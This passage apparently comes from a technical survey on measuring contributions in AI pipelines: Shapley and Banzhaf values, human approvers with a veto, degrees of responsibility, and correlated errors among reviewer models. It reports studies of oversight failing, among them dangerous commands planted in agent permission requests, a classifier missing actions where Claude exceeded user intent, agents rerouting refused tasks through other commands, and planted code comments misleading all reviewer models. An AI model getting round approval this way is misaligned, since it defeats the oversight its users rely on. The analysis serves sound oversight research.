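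Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers need facts from several passages. They compared the sources it selected with those that people had marked as relevant. With GPT-4.1 nano as the scoring model, the overlap (the number of sources in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.88. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values from reruns, and KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. Across their experiments, the Kendall correlation between MaxShapley's values and the exact values was above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of all pairs of sources would be in the opposite order, which is a lot if the values determine payments.

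The two games also measure different things. If the generator can already supply a fact from its training, a passage stating that fact adds nothing in the rerun game, but MaxShapley still gives it full credit. A misleading passage can have a negative value in the rerun game, whereas MaxShapley never scores a source below zero and gives credit to a passage that supports a wrong answer. MaxShapley is therefore a reasonable way to pay for relevant sources, but finding the passage that caused a mistake requires the reruns.

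*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) applies a similar idea to training records. It places one record in the prompt and measures how much more likely the model becomes to produce the desired response to a related record. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it measures how much reading a record helps the model, which may differ from how much training on it would help.

### Can data and models share one game?

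A company might want one list of values covering its models, its retriever and its training data. The difficulty is that training data has no effect without a model, and a model has no skill without training data. Take the question-answering pipeline without its checker, and suppose that its generator consists of a model M trained on two datasets, X and Y. The accuracies are:

| Training data | M alone | M with retriever R |
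|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| X and Y | 0.40 | 0.70 |

One mistake is to list values from separate games together. In the pipeline game, the trained generator has a Shapley value of 0.55 and R has 0.15. In a Data Shapley game for the generator alone, X has 0.25 and Y has 0.15. The four values add up to 1.10, more than the pipeline's accuracy of 0.70, because the generator's 0.55 already includes everything it learned from X and Y.

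A flat game with R, M, X and Y as four equal players avoids the double counting. But its results depend on how finely the analyst divides the model. Suppose that someone lists the model's design and the computing power for training as two players instead of one, and that training needs both. The system has not changed, but every other player's value falls:

| Player | Two-level game | Flat game | Flat game, model as two players |
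|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever R | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.090 |
| Model M | shared out to X and Y | 0.342 | 0.463 in total |
| Dataset X | 0.325 | 0.142 | 0.090 |
| Dataset Y | 0.225 | 0.092 | 0.057 |

In the two-level game, the analyst first values the trained generator against R, which gives the generator 0.55 and R 0.15, as before. The analyst then divides the 0.55 between X and Y by working out what the generator's value would have been with only one of them. It would be 0.45 with X alone and 0.35 with Y alone. The 0.45 is the 0.30 that the generator would score by itself plus half of the 0.30 that R adds. X therefore adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, an average of 0.325, and Y gets the remaining 0.225. This is the Owen value with X and Y as one group and M always present.

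In the two-level game, R's value no longer depends on how the analyst describes the inside of the generator, but the game does not settle how to divide the 0.55 between the model and its data. If M's developer also claims a share and joins the second game as a player, M gets 0.317, and X and Y fall to 0.142 and 0.092. M and the data are each useless without the other, so no experiment can separate their contributions. The Shapley value splits the credit by symmetry, but the parties could just as reasonably agree on another split in a contract.

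A company that already owns M and is deciding which dataset to license again doesn't need that split. Training M without X would lower the pipeline's accuracy by 0.20, and training M without Y would lower it by 0.10.

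## Measuring the influence of human approvers

In the release gate, the approver H has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 1/2, however H uses the veto. Suppose the models vote as independent fair coins and so support half of all proposals. An approver who consents 98% of the time without reading anything then changes the outcome of 1% of proposals. An approver who copies the models' majority never changes an outcome, because the same changes would ship if H's consent were automatic.

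When a company advertises a human in the loop, people can understand this as three different claims, which need separate measures. The company may mean only that someone can block a release, but customers may think that this person sometimes does so, or that the releases are better as a result.

### A right, its use and its results

Coleman's power to prevent action is the most direct measure of the right to block, and it equals 1 for H. An auditor can calculate it from the rule before H makes any decisions.

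To measure how often H uses the right to refuse, the auditor can count the proposals that the models support and H refuses, then divide by the total number of proposals. This compares H with automatic consent, which is what the company would have if it dropped the approval step. If the models support half of all proposals, the approver who refuses 2% at random blocks 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%, of them. If the models supported 90%, the same approver would block 1.8%.

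Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure a person's share in outcomes as the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's contribution is known. In the release gate with fair-coin models, this share is 0 for the approver who copies the majority and about 7% for the one who refuses 2% of changes at random. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share is often low even in systems that give the person major functions, so policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. A high share is not necessarily good, however, since an approver who tosses a coin for every change would have a share of 62%.

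The third measure is the improvement in decisions. If each faulty release costs a and each delay to a good change costs b, the gain from having an approver is:

gain = a × (faulty changes blocked) − b × (good changes blocked)

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes that the models support are faulty, that a faulty release costs 10 and that delaying a good change costs 1. Three approvers with the same veto then compare as follows:

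| Approver | Changes blocked | Faulty changes among them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 2% at random | 20 | 1 | −9 |
| Refuses 2% after reading | 20 | 18 | 178 |

The last two approvers block equally often, but one does slight harm and the other prevents more than a third of the faulty releases. The gain leaves out some benefits of a careful approver, such as comments that improve a change or the extra care engineers take when they know someone will read their work.

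### What a person knows that the models do not

An approver can improve decisions only by knowing something that the models' votes do not already reveal. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure this with an imaginary decision-maker who knows all the relevant statistics and makes the best possible use of any information. Let R(V) be the average payoff that this decision-maker achieves after seeing the information V. If M stands for the models' output and H for the person's judgement, the value that the person adds is:

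R(M and H) − R(M)

For the approvers in the table, the information value is 0, 0 and 178. The random refusals are worth 0 instead of −9 because the ideal decision-maker would ignore them. An approver who refused every good change and passed every faulty one would have a gain of −950 but an information value of 500, because the ideal decision-maker would do the opposite of each recommendation. Information value is an upper limit on what a person's judgement could add, and the actual gain may be much lower.

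A medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows why the approver's own accuracy is a poor guide to this value. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not, and their errors are independent. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two.

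To turn these probabilities into values, suppose that treating a sick patient gains 1 and treating a healthy one loses 1. Among a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The AI alone flags 700 of them and 9,990 healthy people, so the best policy is to treat nobody, and the AI's information is worth 0. The doctor's information alone is also worth 0. Both flag 490 sick patients and about 100 healthy ones, so treating only those patients gains 390. The doctor's information adds 390 to the AI's, and in a game between the two, each has a Shapley value of 195. If the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray and always flagged the same patients, the second flag would leave the probability of disease at 6.5% and add nothing.

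Guo and colleagues use the Shapley value because some pieces of information are useful only in combination. They applied it to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake, saw a computer vision model's prediction, and could then revise their judgement. The players were seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face. A feature scored highly if it could still have improved the judgements. The flickering face scored highest for people judging alone and lowest for the model, so the model was already using a clue that people had missed. Showing people the model's prediction reduced their score for this feature, but it stayed well above the model's.

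Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested whether information value predicts real improvement. In a crowdsourced experiment, people improved more with help from a model that had more information to add to their own judgements. This supports using the measure to choose a model for a given group of people. It is weaker evidence about approvers, because calculating what a person's judgement adds to a model assumes that the system uses that judgement well.

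Amin and colleagues separate the information from its use. For common measures of error, they prove that:

actual benefit of the AI's advice = value of its new information − loss from using it badly

The loss can exceed the value, for example when people treat advice as independent evidence although it is based on facts they already know. Suppose someone has to estimate a quantity that varies around zero with a variance of 1, and has one measurement with an error variance of 1. The best estimate is half the measurement, with an average squared error of 0.50. An AI then reports the same measurement. If the person treats this as a second, independent measurement, their estimate will be two thirds of the measurement, and the error will rise to 0.56 even though the AI was as accurate as the person.

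An approver can double-count evidence when the models' reviews and the approver's own confidence both come from the same passing tests. Amin and colleagues also conclude that sufficiently capable AI will do better alone than with a person who keeps double-counting. That conclusion follows from their assumption that people's use of AI never improves, so it supports training approvers as much as removing them.

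All these calculations require knowing which decisions were right. A company often learns that a faulty change shipped, but it rarely finds out whether a blocked change would have caused trouble. It would have to examine a sample of shipped and blocked changes in depth, including changes that everyone approved.

### How often people refuse, and what they miss

The most detailed figures on approval come from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. However, the same users reject 39% of the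 plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when the question seems worth their attention.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

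Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) decides in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, including 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. These counts are enough to calculate how much a person would contribute if a command were stopped whenever either the person or the classifier objected. The figures are percentages of the dangerous commands:

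| Player | Alone | Shapley value | Added to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 13.6 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Classifier | 89.0 | 82.5 | 76.0 |

The Banzhaf values are the same here. The 0.6 is the relevant figure for a company that already uses the classifier and is considering adding manual approval. The dangerous commands that the testers caught were mostly ones that the classifier also caught, so they caught only six of the 116 that it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's.

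Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and the conditions probably made the testers less careful, since they were not working on their own code and approving an action could not harm them. The test also did not measure unnecessary refusals, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. In its earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. The drop from 17% to 5% over a session is harder to attribute to the company's interests, since it compares testers with other testers.

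Developers' own accounts also suggest that close review is far from universal. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files and 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and this difference could easily be due to chance. A company therefore cannot infer from good code review that its engineers also check what the agent does while writing the code.

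Developers who knew about the risks did not report being more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The percentages are rough because the sample was not representative and developers reported their own behavior. They may also have understated careless habits.

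Approval requests often give the approver little information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews the designs in use and finds that most approval prompts show only a command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. The paper examines 290 reports of problems, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. These reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people rarely write a report when it works.

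Some users give up the right to block actions altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. While that mode is on, the user has no veto, so a Shapley or Banzhaf value calculated from the official approval rule would be wrong.

Refusals can also overstate a person's influence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to do a refused task. If the agent deletes the same files with a different command, the refusal counts as a block but has changed nothing. An auditor should therefore count prevented outcomes instead of refused requests. The same study warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so a rising approval rate is not evidence of growing trust.

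### Putting a person into a coalition

To calculate H's value from measured performance instead of the voting rule, an engineer needs the system's score for different coalitions. With H present, the three models form eight combinations. An engineer can test a model on the same 100 changes in each combination because the model keeps no memory between tests. But H will remember a change after the first review and may recognise the fault in the second review.

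The engineer could give each combination different changes, but at 100 changes per combination that would take 800 reviews, and H's skill and attention might drift over so many. Using different people for each combination avoids both problems, but the result is then the value of a typical approver, not of H. A company designing a process often needs that value, but using it to assess one employee would be unfair.

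H also usually reads the models' reviews before deciding, so H's judgement in the full system is not the one H would make alone. A low score could mean either that H knows little or that H deferred to the models. The video experiment that Guo and colleagues analysed dealt with this by recording each person's judgement before showing the model's prediction. A company could do the same, but an approver who has to commit to an answer first may read more carefully than usual, in which case the company would be measuring a better process than the one it uses.

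H's care also depends on the rest of the system. If a model that filters out trivial requests is removed, H faces more requests, and Anthropic's results suggest that H will catch fewer dangerous ones. If H knows that a model is absent, H may instead read more closely. In either case, the drop in performance when the model is removed depends partly on how H's care changes. Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who gave their agents more autonomy compensated by reviewing actions more closely. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, greater autonomy instead went with more frequent approval without close review.

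In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) distinguish the share of the outcome that an ideal user would contribute, the share observed in people's behaviour, and the share that people believe they contributed. A company that asks its approvers how much difference they make measures only the third.

Planting known faults, as Anthropic did, is probably the most practical way to measure what an approver catches. Each fault appears once, in the normal course of work, and the company knows the right answer. But a precise estimate requires many faults. If an approver catches 13.6% of planted faults, an estimate from 100 of them has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Planting that many for every approver would take a long time, and people would start to look for them. Pooling a whole team's results is more realistic.

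### Responsibility for one release

The measures so far average over many decisions, but after a faulty change has shipped, an investigator wants to know who was responsible for that release. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility* for a single outcome. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the person's action. If the action was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

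If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other votes must change before one supporter's vote matters, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

In the release gate, suppose that all four vote yes. H could have stopped the release alone, so H's degree is 1. Model A could not, because B and C would still have supported the change. If either B or C had voted no, A's vote would have mattered, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B and C have the same degree as A. Other votes give other results:

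| Votes | Outcome | H | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four yes | Ships | 1 | 1/2 each |
| H, A and B yes, C no | Ships | 1 | 1 for A and B, 0 for C |
| H no, all models yes | Blocked | 1 | 0 each |
| All four no | Blocked | 1/3 | 1/3 each |

H is fully responsible (degree 1) for every release, even if H only copies the models, because refusing would have stopped it. Yet an approver who copies the models has no effect on which changes ship, compared with automatic consent. These results are compatible because the degree of responsibility compares a particular approval with a refusal, while the effect on outcomes compares H's habit with a policy of always approving.

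An approver can be responsible in this sense without being at fault. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as a person's expected degree of responsibility, taken over the situations that the person thought possible before acting. If H knew only that 5% of the changes that the models support are faulty, H's blame for shipping a faulty one is 0.05. If H should have read the change, and reading it would have made the fault obvious, H's blame by that standard is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern raise the same issue about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects, and note that legal theories differ on which state of knowledge to use. For an approver who saw only a command to run setup.py, the question would be whether the job included opening the file.

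A common objection to the degree of responsibility is that it depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes, not on how many such sets exist. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, in which either players 1 and 3 or players 2 and 3 could together have changed the outcome. Each player has a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value of the game in which these pairs win is 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others, which seems a better description. Chockler and Halpern admit a similar weakness, since a lone voter who decides an election by 1 to 0 has a degree of 1, and so does each of the 100 voters who win by 100 to 99. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

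The Shapley value divides responsibility among the players, but responsibility for one decision need not be divisible. If ten approvers must all consent and all do, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a degree of responsibility of 1. An approver of a dangerous release could cite the 1/10 to claim only a tenth of the responsibility, even though their refusal alone would have prevented it. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury. Chockler adds in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility in practice.

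This reply is convincing for an approver with a veto, whose refusal alone would have changed the outcome. It is less convincing for the three-player example, where nobody could have changed the outcome alone and player 3 had more ways than the others to change it by acting with others. The degrees are also no use for dividing compensation, since they add up to 2.5 rather than 1 when all four voters in the release gate say yes.

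## Components that vote alike

The Banzhaf value of 1/4 for each model in the release gate is calculated on the assumption that the four voters decide independently, each by tossing a fair coin. Language models trained on similar text are unlikely to vote that way. If A, B and C usually return the same verdict, B and C rarely split, so A's vote rarely changes the outcome. Political scientists have debated the same assumption about human voters, and they had a century of election results to test it on.

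### A test on election results

If n people vote by tossing fair coins, one side's share of the vote has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so large elections should nearly always be close. The probability that one vote is decisive is then about 0.8/√n. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tests this coin-toss model on American presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000, elections to Congress and state legislatures, and European national elections.

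They fitted a curve of the form c × n^α to the winning margin, measured as a share of the vote. If voters tossed coins, α would be −0.5. The best fit was −0.16 for the presidential results, and α was closer to 0 than to −0.5 in every other data set. Overall, margins shrank at most roughly as n^−0.1, so the probability of a decisive vote fell roughly as n^−0.9, which is close to 1/n. If one district has 100 times as many voters as another, a vote in the larger district is a tenth as likely to be decisive under coin tossing, but only about a sixtieth as likely at the n^−0.9 rate.

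Gelman and colleagues used a simulation to show why the prediction fails. For each presidential election, they shifted the results so that the national vote was tied, then combined the 435 congressional districts at random into artificial states. This removed any swing shared by voters across a state, a region or the whole country. The best-fitting α was then −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss prediction. Real elections differ because a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction.

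The best voting weights depend on how voters' opinions are correlated. Penrose recommended giving each country in a world assembly votes in proportion to the square root of its population, but Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair. Kirsch and Langner (2018), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, derive both recommendations from one model. Square-root weights are best if all voters are independent. Proportional weights are best if the voters within each country share an opinion that varies from one proposal to the next, as in Straffin's model. If populations are large and the same opinion sways every country, all sets of weights do about equally well. Likewise, an engineer will probably gain little by adjusting the voting weights of near-identical reviewers.

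### Power from the rule and power in practice

Felsenthal and Machover (2003) had already answered this kind of objection in their reply to another critic, *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*. They argue that a priori power depends only on the decision rule, so election results cannot refute the Banzhaf value as a measure of it. Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, justifies counting all combinations of votes equally on the grounds that each voter has the right to choose either way.

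Gelman and colleagues respond that counting all voters equally does not require counting all combinations of votes equally, because a model can treat every voter alike and still make their votes correlated. They agree that a constitution should ignore passing patterns, such as Utah's distance from the political centre, but say it should not ignore a pattern that appears in every system they examined. Their argument is convincing when the index supports advice about how many votes to give each country, because that advice depends on how often large elections are close. It does not affect the claim that the approver H can stop any release, which is true however anyone votes.

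*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* tests a different kind of power, despite a title that sounds like a rebuttal. In its experiment, participants traded votes in online chat rooms designed to exclude other political forces, and two standard indices matched the power that the participants' votes gave them. The models in the release gate do not trade votes, so the result has little bearing on them.

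An auditor needs the value computed from the rule to check whether H has the authority that a company's policy promises, or to compare two draft rules for a gate whose models may soon change. A value computed from measured behaviour is better for deciding whether a third model is worth its cost, or for estimating how often one corrupted model could get a faulty change released.

### Errors that language models share

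*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Pairs drawn from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

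In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% may reflect shared good judgement as well as shared errors.

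*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend among 130 models, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. The study grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. The two studies are not fully independent, since both use results from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

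The measure that Kim and colleagues use does not work for the release gate, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. For such verdicts, the measure that Goel and colleagues use reduces to a simpler one, if one ignores how confident the models are:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were independent. For two reviewer models that are each right on 90% of changes, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 91% of changes, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

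Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied approve-or-reject votes like those in the gate. They collected votes from 28 models on four tasks, including a review of 357 short programs, 157 of which had a planted fault. They modeled each vote as depending on a hidden score, and used the correlation between two models' scores to measure how much the models err together. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00, so taking the majority of three votes from the same model gained almost nothing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes that people's errors are less repetitive, but averaging one person's repeated estimates also helps less than averaging different people's.

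With correlated errors, adding reviewers soon stops helping. If each reviewer is right with probability p and the hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, a majority vote is wrong this often:

| Number of reviewers | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
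|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% |
| Very many | 0% | 14% |

Three independent reviewers would have a lower error rate than any number of these correlated ones. An engineer who assumed independence and multiplied the reviewers' error rates would expect the second and third reviewers to lower the combined rate by almost ten percentage points, but they lower it by only three.

Buying models from different suppliers appears to reduce the correlation of their errors slightly at most. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after controlling for capability and task. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, the average correlation of errors among 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula to convert a correlation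 c among N voters into an effective number of independent voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)c). With the overall average correlation of 0.46, Chen's 15 models are equivalent to about two independent voters. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to decide the outcomes of bets, and their correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models may also have lowered the majority's accuracy, since every model had one vote.

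### Changing a vote and learning a vote

Suppose H still tosses a fair coin, but the three models in the release gate often vote together. With probability 0.8, they all copy a single fair draw, and otherwise each votes independently. Each model still votes yes half the time.

Changing A's vote alone matters only if H says yes and B and C disagree. B and C disagree with probability 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, so A is decisive with probability 0.05, compared with 0.25 when the models are independent. But learning that A said yes instead of no raises the probability of a release by 0.45:

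| | When the models copy (0.8) | When they are independent (0.2) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing A's vote | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Effect of learning A's vote | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The two numbers differ because A's vote is evidence about the votes of B and C. If A voted yes, B and C probably did too. But changing A's vote after the models have voted does not change the votes of B and C.

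When each model votes yes half the time and every pair of models has the same correlation c, the effect of changing A's vote is (1 − c)/4 and the effect of learning it is (1 + c)/4. The two effects are equal only if c is 0. Calculating A's power from how often A is on the winning side, using Penrose's relation, also gives (1 + c)/4.

An engineer who wants to know what a bug or an attacker could do by altering A's verdict needs the 0.05. The 0.45 helps someone who sees A's verdict early predict whether the change will ship, but it does not measure A's influence. Suppose a fourth model, D, copies the same draw whenever the others do, but its vote does not count. Learning that D voted for release would still raise the probability of a release by 0.40, even though changing D's vote would not affect the outcome.

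The shared draw also has influence. When the models copy it, changing the draw changes all three votes, which changes the outcome if H consents. The draw's influence is therefore 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.40. In a real system, the draw could represent a shared gap in the models' training data or a code comment that misleads them all. An attacker who could plant such a comment would have eight times as much influence as one who controlled only A.

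Models' votes can be correlated because the models judge the same changes accurately, which is not a fault. Suppose that half of all changes are good and each model judges 90% of changes correctly, with independent errors. The models' votes then have a correlation of 0.64, and A is decisive with probability 0.09. As the models become more accurate, each is decisive less often. A low value may therefore mean that the models share blind spots or that they are all competent. To find out which, the engineer has to check their verdicts against the right answers.

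*Discussion topic* (Machover, 2007) describes a case in which no voter is ever decisive. Five voters decide by majority, and every combination of votes is equally likely except three-to-two splits, which never occur. Changing a single vote therefore never changes the outcome. Machover considers it absurd to conclude that these voters have no influence. He also rejects success as a measure, because a voter with no power can succeed by having the same preferences as a dictator.

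Bovens and Beisbart (2007) concentrate on the harder problem of dependence because they consider it clear how to extend the Banzhaf value to voters who lean towards yes or no. In *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, Beisbart (2007) replaces the single number with a hierarchy of powers. Measuring groups as well as individuals also helps in the release gate. Any two models that vote together can settle the outcome whenever H consents, so a pair has an influence of 0.50 however strongly the models' votes are correlated.

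### Exact copies

Copies also cause trouble when the coalition function is a measured score and nobody votes. In the question-answering pipeline without its checker, a second identical retriever lowered the joint Shapley value for retrieval. With more copies, the joint Banzhaf value falls too:

| Identical retrievers | Joint Shapley value | Joint Banzhaf value | Sum of leave-one-out drops |
|---|---|---|---|
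| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0 |

A retriever adds 0.30 only if it joins after G and before every other retriever. With k retrievers, one of them does so in 1/(k + 1) of the joining orders, so their Shapley values sum to 0.30/(k + 1). Their Banzhaf values sum to 0.30 × k/2ᵏ, which is lower than the Shapley total when there are five or more retrievers. Each retriever's leave-one-out value falls to zero as soon as there is a second retriever, much as it did for the duplicate agents that Lu and colleagues studied.

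The simplest remedy is to merge the copies into one player, which restores the values for a single retriever. Merging is right when the copies are always switched on or off together. Merging can change the total even for voters who are not copies, because values calculated for separate voters do not account for an agreement to vote together. In Felsenthal and Machover's example from the 1958 Council of Ministers, the Banzhaf values of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their value as a bloc would have been 0.75.

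Merging is wrong when the copies can fail separately. If each retriever is available 95% of the time and G never fails, a second retriever on another server raises the pipeline's accuracy by 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.014. Merging the two retrievers in the analysis would hide this benefit.

Copies can also be hard to identify. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. An analyst can merge models whose measured agreement is above some threshold, but the threshold is arbitrary.

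Copies create a different problem when payments depend on the values. Suppose that the company owns G, which is not a player, and suppliers X and Y sell identical retrievers. The gain of 0.30 is divided equally between them. X then lists a second copy of its retriever as a separate product:

| Payment rule | X and Y before | X after | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.15 each | 0.20 | 0.10 |
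| Banzhaf value | 0.15 each | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Share of the Banzhaf total | 1/2 each | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under the Shapley value, X takes money from Y without adding anything. A payment rule is *replication-robust* if a supplier cannot gain by listing copies. Under the raw Banzhaf value, X does not gain from its copy here, although the copy still halves Y's payment. If the company divides a fixed budget in proportion to Banzhaf values, X again gains from the copy.

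Another possible rule reduces a player's Shapley value for each other player that resembles it. If every identical rival halves the value, X and Y start with 0.075 each. After listing a copy, X gets 0.05 in total for its two products, so it loses by copying. But Y's payment also falls, to 0.025, even though Y did nothing, and the payments no longer add up to the gain of 0.30. Merging all of X's products into one player avoids both problems, as long as X cannot list the copy under another company's name.

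### Counting votes as they were cast

A company that records its components' votes can estimate A's decisiveness from those records, without assuming that the votes are independent coin tosses. For each past change, it can reverse A's vote, leave the other votes as they were and apply the rule again. A's measured decisiveness is the fraction of changes for which the outcome reverses. If the true figure is 0.05, an estimate from 1,000 changes has a standard error of about 0.007.

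The records may be incomplete, though. Suppose H sees only the changes that at least two models support. If A and B vote no and C votes yes, A's vote decided the outcome if H would have consented, but nobody asked H. To find out, the company would have to send H a sample of the changes that the models rejected.

This count still treats an approver who always says yes as influential, because a refusal would have stopped some releases. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2018) counts only the smaller of the probability that a vote makes a coalition win and the probability that it does not. An approver who always consents then scores 0. Before the scores are converted into shares, the approver who refuses 2% of changes at random scores 0.01, which matches the 1% of proposals that this approver blocks.

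The correlations between pairs of models do not always show how often all the models are wrong together. Three models could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong in 1/8 of cases. That share falls to zero if the number of wrong models is always even, and rises to 1/4 if it is always odd. Chen, of the company KAIKAKU, calls attention to this all-wrong rate because no method that selects one of the models' answers can be right in those cases.

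On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 of Chen's models failed the same 5.2% of questions, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. These were only 17 questions, and some may have faulty answer keys or correct answers in a form the automatic grader did not recognise. A company should therefore read the cases that all its models fail before concluding that the models share a blind spot.

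When records are too few to count every combination, a statistical model can estimate how often each one occurs. Li and Hai estimated each model's approval rates and the pairwise correlations on half of their test items, then predicted the loss from various committees' errors on the other half. Their predictions had an R² of 0.967, compared with 0.840 when they assumed independence. But allowing for correlation mattered less for choosing how many approvals to require. The average loss on their scale fell from 60.25 under majority rule to 52.50 when they chose the threshold by the relative severity of the two kinds of error while assuming independence. Adding the correlations reduced it only to 50.77.

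They also show that a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a split vote. This can happen when models err together more on faulty changes than on good ones, because full agreement may then mean they have all missed the same fault. A company can check its records for this by comparing how often unanimously approved changes and changes approved by a split vote later turned out to be faulty. It would need new records after replacing a model, since the old votes do not show which errors the new model shares with the others.

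## Components that exchange messages and adapt to one another

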